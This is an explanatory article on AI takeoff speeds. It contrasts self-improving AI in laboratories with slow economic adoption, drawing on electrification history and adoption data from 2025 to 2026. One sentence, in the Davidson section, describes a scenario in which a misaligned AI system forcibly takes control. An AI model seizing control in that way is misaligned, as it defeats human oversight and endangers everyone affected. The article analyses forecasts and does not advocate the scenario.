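# Hard takeoff versus gradual takeoff: adoption delays and self-rewriting AI

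## What do "hard takeoff" and "gradual takeoff" mean?

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff, lasts days to months. A gradual takeoff, which many writers call slow or soft, takes years or decades. A faster takeoff would give people less time to notice and respond. Much of the dispute over which to expect is about economics. New technology has usually changed economies slowly because firms, workers and laws need years to adapt, and AI may do the same. But an AI that can improve itself might advance a long way inside one laboratory before the rest of the economy had adopted even its early versions.

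Authors differ on how fast a takeoff must be to count as hard. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes these classes as seemingly in line with common usage, though many people would call a three-month takeoff hard, and it is only moderate on Bostrom's scale. Bostrom also describes a point during takeoff after which most of the inputs to further growth in machine intelligence come from the AI itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, calls this point the "crossover".

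A takeoff's smoothness is separate from its duration, though the two are easy to confuse. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only a little better than the one before. A discontinuous takeoff includes a jump, perhaps because somebody finds a single insight that turns weak systems into strong ones. Continuous progress can still be steep, and the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the use of "slow" to mean "smooth" in these debates, and adds that a smooth takeoff might well arrive at an earlier date. If mediocre AI systems already speed up research a little, progress gets ahead of where it would have been if everyone had waited for the one great insight.

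### Good's argument and the step it assumes

Discussions of hard takeoff usually start with a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes this passage. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of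 the twentieth century.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better machine does not determine how much better each later one will be. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as numbered premises and identified the assumption it depends on, which he called the proportionality thesis. It says that a given percentage gain in intelligence always brings at least an equal percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers notes that the thesis might also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems need not be better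 designers.

Good's argument also lacks a timescale. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, and "far beyond" human intelligence means a hundred times greater, a multiple Chalmers offers as an example, getting there takes 49 generations. The takeoff then lasts about half a century if the generation time (the time from an AI system to its improved successor) is a year, or about eleven months if it is a week. Chalmers took "soon after" to mean "within decades", while allowing that "within years" would not be unreasonable, so his version of the argument could be entirely correct and the takeoff still be gradual. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of a fast takeoff, called the question of returns on reinvested intelligence an open problem.

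### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Intelligence is hard to measure, and Chalmers concedes that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used paid work instead. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly measures takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate 100% of them. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and the mental part of on-site work, so a plumber's diagnosis of a faulty pipe counts, but the physical repair does not. AI counts as able to automate these tasks only if there is also enough computing power to run as many AI systems as it would take to replace everyone doing them.

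"Readily" means that the engineering and the changes to working routines would be profitable, and that an organisation that made them a priority could finish them within a year. The definition is meant to measure ability, but it also depends a little on how hard AI is to adopt. If AI could do a hospital's scheduling only after the hospital had spent ten years reorganising itself, then on Davidson's definition AI cannot readily do that task.

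Davidson calls growth in what AI *could* do capability takeoff, and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, the growth of what AI actually changes in the world. For the economy, he would measure impact takeoff from the point when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output to a transformation on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Either takeoff could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of most workplaces, and if those barriers fell over many decades, a fast capability takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. Or adoption might speed up as the systems improve, in which case impact would grow faster than capability. In Davidson's extreme case, rules hold AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers never intended,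 forcibly takes control. He suspects that impact matters more than capability, but finds it harder to forecast because more things influence it.

Davidson's measure of takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, at human-level AI. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between the 20% and 100% marks, and then 1 to 12 months from human-level AI to AI that very significantly surpasses people at almost everything. Most of that 1-to-12-month range is a hard takeoff when measured from human level, although people usually consider his report gradualist. A good deal of the apparent disagreement between forecasters comes from measuring different periods in this way.

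### Christiano's output test

For impact takeoff the standard yardstick is economic growth. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test that events could settle. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Converted into steady annual growth, the intervals look like this:

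| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 24 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" is essential because it requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, a hard takeoff would also pass the test for a gradual one, since any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles (unless output shrank in the other years).

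A world that passes this test could still feel very abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before it matched human output, AI produced about 1% as much as people. If human output stayed flat, total output would grow by roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in the five successive years. People would find the first year unremarkable, the second startling, and the last three unlike anything on record. Output would not quite double in the first four years, but a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so this counts as a slow takeoff.

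AI Impacts applied this test to estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC and found two apparent failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the arrival of farming, but records for that period are sparse. The industrial revolution counts as slow on this test. In the data Davidson used, the doubling that ended in 1820 took 223 years, the next took 83 and the one after that 33, so each was two to three times as fast as the last. He calls growth fast when the ratio between successive doubling times is 4 or more, and slow when it is 2 or less. For AI, his best guess was a ratio of 3 or 4 for a couple of steps, then slightly under 2, but he put the chance of a step with a ratio above 8 at more than 20%. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff but gives a fast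 one about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Output is limited as a warning signal because, as Davidson points out, economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. Partly for that reason, he gave most weight to measures of capability.

### How a present AI system is made and used

It is hard to judge claims about an AI "improving itself" without knowing roughly what an AI system consists of. A present-day chatbot or coding assistant is built on a neural network, which is essentially an enormous arithmetic formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. These are set by training rather than by hand. Engineers feed the network huge quantities of text and other data, and an ordinary computer program adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Later stages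 of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. A large training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a file of weights that contains most of what the network has learned, and the laboratory can copy this file at will.

The weights only turn an input into an output. To let the model do work, engineers put a scaffold around it, which is an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can open files, run code and read the results. A model that works in a loop like this, choosing each step based on the result of the last one, is called an agent. Laboratories use agents in their own work, often before releasing the underlying model. This is called internal deployment.

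All of this uses compute, the hardware and processing that AI needs. Laboratories use compute to train new models, run finished ones and conduct experiments. Many of these experiments are small trial runs that test whether a change to the data, the network or the training program helps before it is used in a large run. Successful experiments often raise algorithmic efficiency, so the next model needs less training compute to reach the same ability.

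Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a laboratory that has trained a human-level AI could run many copies of it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* repeats a rough calculation of Davidson's, which assumes that training takes 10^32 arithmetic operations (at 2020 levels of algorithmic efficiency) over four months, or about 10^25 operations a second. If each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, a tenth of that capacity could run 100 million copies at once. No employer has ever been able to add staff in this way, though the inputs are guesses, and 100 million copies waiting for the same few experiments to finish would not do the work of 100 million researchers.

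AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Much of it consists of writing training code, launching experiments and interpreting the results, and an AI agent can attempt each of these jobs. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps produce better AI, which then contributes more. A coding assistant that helps researchers finish their programs slightly sooner is already a weak form of it, and a laboratory whose agents did all the research would be the strongest.

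### The two claims

Two claims about AI need testing. The first is that adoption lags, the years between a technology becoming available and being widely and productively used, will keep change gradual however capable AI systems become. The second is that self-improvement can bypass those lags, because AI is improved on computers inside a few companies whose staff build the tools and use them the same day. This process can continue without hospitals, courts or building firms adopting anything.

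Both claims could be true. AI might advance quickly in the laboratory while the wider economy changes at its usual pace, which would be a fast capability takeoff with a slow impact takeoff. The claims conflict only in their stronger forms. The stronger adoption-lag claim is that laboratories depend on the outside world for money, chips and data, so lags there would slow capabilities too. The stronger bypass claim is that a sufficiently capable AI could also cut the time that firms and governments need to put it to use.

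## Why does automation take years to spread through an economy?

Automation spreads slowly because employers need more than a working machine. Somebody has to find out what the machine is good for and pay for the changes it requires. Staff have to rearrange their work and connect the new equipment to the old. The machine has to be dependable enough to satisfy customers, regulators and insurers, and people still have to do whatever it can't. Each of these steps takes time, and some can't start until others have finished.

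*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known case that AI will follow this course. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, may well transform the economy, but over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis by Second Thoughts that both researchers reviewed in draft, sets out the four stages in their argument. Invention produces new methods, such as better ways of training models. Innovation turns those methods into products for a particular use. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion here means the changes to working processes, organisations, laws and norms that allow people to use the product well, though economists often use the word for the whole spread of a technology.

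In an example from the legal journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and the hard part is getting large numbers of law firms to take up the tool. A firm that buys the tool has adopted it. Diffusion also requires the firm to decide who checks the results, how to bill for work that used to take a junior lawyer a day, and who is responsible for a false citation. Technology companies control invention and innovation, but they have much less control over adoption and diffusion.

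### What factories did with electric motors

Economists often illustrate long adoption delays with the electrification of American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this example to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that a factory probably first ran machinery on it the following year. Yet in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machines, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

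In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried power from this shaft to shorter ones, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop the whole factory.

The first owners to buy motors mostly put them where the steam engine had been and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's existing shafts. In the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, probably the first large example, had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting. "Unit drive" put a motor on every machine and eliminated the shafts.

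Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. Devine reports that group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of costs. Unit drive could look even worse, because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Salesmen had promised lower coal bills, but the larger benefit, which they had not foreseen, came from getting rid of the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move them without disturbing their neighbours, and run overhead cranes anywhere in the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates came from enthusiasts, but the gains were far larger than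 any possible saving on coal.

Learning of this kind is slow even when a technology requires little reorganisation. Farmers planted hybrid corn in the same fields as the old seed, yet according to Beck in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, it took about twenty years from the founding of the first hybrid seed company in 1926 for hybrid corn to cover 90% of the American Corn Belt. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about why they had waited and found that adoption followed an S-shaped curve, starting slowly while a few farmers experimented.

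Factory owners also waited because it did not pay to replace "still serviceable" plants that suited water and steam power, according to David, whom Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. An owner could put motors into an old building but could not easily give it the new layout. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* points out that a steam-powered factory had to be strong enough to carry its huge shafts, while an electric one could be light and airy. The best electric layouts were also on a single storey. Architects and electrical engineers needed experience to work out the details for many kinds of plant in many places. Some owners never switched to the new layout, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its shafts in 1962.

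The table combines Devine's figures with the 1919 share from David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Factory output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 220 |

In the first twenty years the share rose at least tenfold, but output per hour rose by only 28%. In the next ten, output per hour rose by 72%. The timing fits David's account, because firms built many new, fully electric plants in the 1920s. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

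Electricity was not the only cause of the 1920s surge, however. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Power from regional utilities had also become cheaper, and economic conditions favoured investment. The case is therefore good evidence that factories took decades to use electric motors well, but weaker evidence of how much of the surge came from using them well.

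### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

Much of the investment that AI requires is staff time spent on retraining, cleaning up records and redesigning procedures. Unlike a new factory building, this time does not appear in a firm's accounts as an investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, shows how this omission distorts productivity statistics.

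Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm buys an AI system, and ten employees spend a year reorganising the work around it. Output falls to 90 units while the firm still pays all 100 employees, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the reorganisation has lasting value. The following year, all 100 return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although output is only 20% above where it started. National statistics understate productivity growth in the first period because they leave out the asset that the employees are building. They overstate it later, when the asset raises output but the statistics still omit the work that went into it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

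When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their correction to computer hardware and software in the United States, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) came out about 16% above the official level at the end of 2017. Physical capital followed a similar pattern during electrification. In Devine's data, manufacturing output per unit of capital fell by 30% between 1899 and 1919, then rose by about half in the 1920s. Part of the reason may be that many factories under group drive added motors to their existing equipment, as David and Wright describe.

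Because of the J-curve, flat productivity figures are poor evidence that AI is useless. They are also poor evidence that a boom is coming, since a technology that never pays off would produce the same early dip. Part of the dip is a measurement error, but the wait for the benefits is real.

### Old systems, reliability and liability

New software has to work with whatever an organisation already uses, and with habits that nobody has written down. Second Thoughts reports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so an AI cannot simply read it, and that firms keep other valuable knowledge as trade secrets. Hospitals also have work to do after they buy a clinical AI tool. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) recommends that they fit each tool into staff routines, train its users, monitor its performance and fairness, and make clear who is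 accountable for its risks throughout its life. Each hospital has to do this work itself, even if a software company can copy the program to a thousand hospitals in a day.

Reliability causes a separate delay, because a system can be very capable on average and still fail too often to use unsupervised. If an AI gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is 82%, which is still too low for payroll or prescriptions. Proving that a system is reliable also takes time. Self-driving cars have taken two decades, partly because their developers have to test each stage on real roads. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of training against itself.

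Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly in safety-critical uses, where they say diffusion lags decades behind innovation. Their main reason is that the more complex and less intelligible a model is, the harder it is for developers to anticipate in testing all the conditions it will be used in. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital software supplier Epic. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

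The Epic case also counts somewhat against Kapoor and Narayanan. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had put the tool into use since 2017, and it did not need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review first. A safety-critical tool therefore spread quite widely before outsiders had established whether it worked. Caution is partly a choice society makes, and Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast includes recommendations for society as well as predictions about it.

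Formal approval can also move faster than the forecast suggests. City Journal counts more than 1,200 FDA-approved AI applications, up from roughly 40 a decade earlier. But approval only completes the innovation stage, and most of these applications help doctors read scans and leave the decisions to them. Regulators also have trouble keeping up with products that keep changing. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that a developer can update a sepsis-prediction algorithm weekly, so the tool may have changed by the time a traditional clinical trial ends. A hospital then has to choose between an older version with evidence and a newer one without it. Where no regulator is involved, fear of lawsuits or of losing customers can slow adoption much as a rule would.

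### Tasks that stay manual

Even after an organisation has dealt with all of this, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the gain from those it can. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and AI does eight of them without taking any of the worker's time. The worker now needs two hours for what used to take ten, so output per hour rises fivefold. Improving the AI at those eight tasks cannot raise output per hour any further while the other two stay as they are. In general, if AI removes a share *s* of the working time, output per hour can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). That is 20 when *s* is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. Computer engineers call the same rule Amdahl's law.

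The gain is at most fivefold. If the worker spends an extra hour checking the AI's output, the ten-hour job takes three hours instead of two, and the gain falls to 3.3 times.

Economists call the remaining tasks weak links, because the slowest necessary step limits the whole process. The limit can be severe when the slow step takes up most of the time. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients, designing it instantly would shorten the whole process only from ten years to eight. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the idea to organisations, where the last 5% of a process may consist of taste, creativity or bureaucracy, and so still move at a human pace after machines have taken over the rest.

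Weak links help explain why AI can be very good at parts of an occupation without replacing its workers. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, who recently seemed vulnerable to automation. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still cannot fully perform any job that existed in 2022.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, a weak link limits output only while people need that step, and they sometimes find a way around it. Technologik's example is the Indian pharmaceutical industry of the 1990s, which got past the bottlenecks of Western drug research with much cheaper manufacturing, though this took years of trial, regulatory work and adaptation. Second, weak links limit the size of the gain, but the gain can still be huge. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 54 years to grow fivefold, so a fivefold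 rise in output per hour within a few years would be an upheaval. It is the adoption lags that make a rise that fast unlikely.

### Have adoption lags shortened?

Electrification is one case from one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. The technologies ranged from steamships and railways to personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay varied widely between countries and technologies. It was shorter for newer technologies.

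This lag ends when a country adopts a technology, which may be long before most of its firms use it well. The 45-year figure is also an average over rich and poor countries, so it is a poor guide to how long a new technology would take to reach the United States. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they used them. So it is fairly clear that technologies now arrive sooner, but much less clear whether the time from arrival to full use has shortened.

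Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, depending on the measure. A widely reported survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% within three. But a personal computer was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. Most of the people in the survey used AI infrequently, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

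AI could spread faster than earlier technologies did. Second Thoughts suggests that a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to an existing job, so firms would not need to rebuild the job around it the way they rebuilt factories around motors. Start-ups or lightly regulated countries might also adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else. The historical averages cannot rule this out, because none of the technologies they cover could help install itself.

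### What adoption lags show about the pace of invention

When people do the adapting, change is gradual because they have to adapt one workplace at a time. An architect who has learned to design electric factories cannot copy that skill to every other architect. Employers also start at different times, and one with a worn-out building has good reason to switch years before one whose building is nearly new. Any one firm may change suddenly, but adoption across thousands of firms is still slow.

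An adoption lag begins when a technology becomes available, so its length does not show how soon inventors will produce a better version. According to Devine, most observers already believed by 1904 that individual motors would eventually drive nearly all large machine tools. Factories lagged well behind the engineers' ideas for the next two decades. Medical AI is in a similar position if its developers can release new versions faster than anyone can run a trial.

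Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays a warning from the financial firm Citadel Securities against assuming that AI will spread at a compounding rate just because it can speed up its own improvement. The warning is sound, but it would be equally wrong to infer from slow adoption that AI must be improving slowly. That inference also assumes that invention depends on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this assumption because they think developers need feedback from real use. The history of electrification cannot settle whether slow adoption would slow AI's improvement, because electric motors did not help design later motors.

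Adoption lags do not delay every effect of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude misuse from their argument about slow diffusion, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works.

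## How fast is AI being adopted outside the laboratories?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten. One reason is that researchers mean different things by adoption. Access means a person or firm could use AI at an affordable price. Any use means they have used it at least once in some recent period, perhaps only to reword an email. Intensive use means AI does a substantial share of the work. The measured effect on output is the change in how much a firm or country produces. People can start using a chatbot within days of its release, but the retraining and reorganisation that took factories decades come later, so the number of users is a poor measure of output.

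### Access and use by individuals

In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can try a capable chatbot at little or no cost. OpenAI told reporters on December 2 that more than 1.2 billion people now use ChatGPT every week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's earlier disclosures, starting with 100 million in November 2023. Weekly users doubled from 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025, then grew by half over roughly the next year. OpenAI reached a billion about seven months later than it had expected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026).

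Just over 100 million people have a paid ChatGPT subscription, or about one in twelve weekly users. This is only a rough measure of heavy use, because it includes staff whose employers pay for their subscriptions.

Many people in the United States use generative AI for work, but far fewer do so daily. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used it for work. Daily use rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later, according to a survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues cited in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*.

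### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau has the longest regular series on AI use by firms. Every two weeks it asks a large sample of employers whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, but it then broadened the question to any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only for its accounts should therefore have answered "no" before the change and "yes" after it. The writer Dror Poleg warns against treating the resulting jump in reported use as growth in adoption.

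The table combines figures from Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*, the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and TechInformed's summary of research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

| Period | Use the question covered | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
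| November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function | 18% |
| April to June 2026 | Any business function | just over 21% |

Adoption is clearly rising under both versions of the question, though four in five firms still answered "no" in mid-2026. Most American employers are small, and large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises last winter's figure from 18% to 32%.

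Growth has not been perfectly steady. In November 2025 Mint estimated that the staff-weighted share had recently slipped by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at firms with more than 250 employees, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". The rise since then suggests that this was a pause at most, although the figures can't be compared directly because the question changed. Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2025 over 20% expected to be using it six months later, which was very close to the actual share. In 2023 they had expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

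Yotzov and colleagues found a much higher figure than the Census at almost the same time. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% of the firms used AI. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered and how broadly they understood the question, though the surveys also cover different countries. In Britain the share rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% in January 2026, according to klementoninvesting's *High hopes*. The Census series is the better guide to how many American businesses have adopted AI, while the executive survey is more useful for learning what happened after firms adopted it.

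### How intensively do they use it?

The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. Only 7% reported using it for more than five hours. American workers averaged about 1.8 hours, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the 2,473 small businesses in an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 74% had no formal policy on how employees should use it. The owners surveyed had been through the bank's training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most small business owners.

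Businesses that use AI seem to be applying it to more serious work. The share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42% in two years, while the share using it to write marketing material fell from 74% to 65%.

Heavy use is concentrated in very few firms. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July, and the top 10% about $650. The top figure was more than 600 times what a typical company spent, which implies that a typical company spent at most about $12 per employee. An average over all firms would therefore be a poor guide to the few that might already be reorganising around AI. Adoption could speed up suddenly if those firms prove much more productive, because their competitors will have to copy them or lose business, but it could slow down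 if they prove to have overspent.

### What effect can firms measure?

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said that AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said that it had not changed employment. The average effect on productivity was 0.29% over the whole three years.

Central banks helped run most of the survey, the respondents were unpaid, and staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta checked the identities of those in the American part. These are strengths because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors. But an executive may not know how much time AI saves employees, and sales per employee may not reflect benefits that firms pass on to customers as lower prices or better service. Most of the three years also came before agents could do long tasks. And some of the firms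 may be in the early dip of the productivity J-curve, paying staff to reorganise before this produces any gains.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report more positive results in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 American executives. They found gains in labour productivity, which varied between sectors, and the executives expected larger gains in 2026. According to a column on the same research published by the Japanese institute RIETI, most of the spending on AI went on subscriptions and services.

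Executives in the four-country survey expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, while cutting employment by 0.7%. American executives were the most optimistic, predicting a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. That would be a welcome improvement in a rich country with slow productivity growth, but it is far from an impact takeoff.

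Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

These totals can hide larger effects on particular groups. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the most exposed occupations. They also cite Teutloff and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50%. By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024. The freelance result fits the theory of adoption lags, because a client who stops hiring a translator has no department to reorganise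 and nobody to retrain, and so avoids most of the usual causes of delay.

### From faster tasks to finished products

Experiments mostly find that AI helps with the work itself, even though firms report little effect. Yotzov and colleagues review studies that found large gains among customer-support agents at a software firm and on writing assignments, as well as gains in legal analysis, consulting and programming. The difficulty is turning faster work on individual tasks into greater output of finished products.

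Weak links are one reason, as a hypothetical example from software development shows. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding four times as fast while testing, review and design take as long as before. The release then takes 70% of the original time, so a team can produce 43% more releases.

A count of releases could also mislead in either direction. Developers may use the time they save to improve existing products, which the count would miss. Or they may publish more software than people have time to use.

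People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

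That trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. In early 2026 METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that its data could not reliably show by how much. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason for caution about surveys such as the Goldman Sachs one, in which 93% of AI users reported a positive effect on their business without having measured it.

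### The case that AI is spreading unusually fast

Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that generative AI reached twice as many American adults as the personal computer had, and in less time. In their data, the internet had also reached only about 20% of adults after two years. ChatGPT reached a billion users in under four years. Facebook took six years according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), or eight and a half according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The two sources probably count from different starting points, since Facebook opened to students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006.

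Part of AI's lead comes from these earlier technologies. A ChatGPT user in 2023 already owned a phone and had an internet connection, so customers had much of the equipment needed to use AI before it arrived. This makes the comparison with the computer somewhat unfair, but it is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster.

Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than a count of users, because customers have to pay. Mediasat reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in its latest quarter and that OpenAI brings in $10 billion a quarter, a combined annual rate of $108 billion. Prices have been falling, so use may have grown faster than revenue. The Korea Times notes that OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models by 80% in July, as customers sought to reduce their costs.

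Even so, $108 billion is only about 2% of the $5 trillion a year in added world output at which Davidson would start measuring an impact takeoff. Revenue does not measure added output directly. AI might be worth several times what customers pay for it, or less than they pay if many of them are still experimenting.

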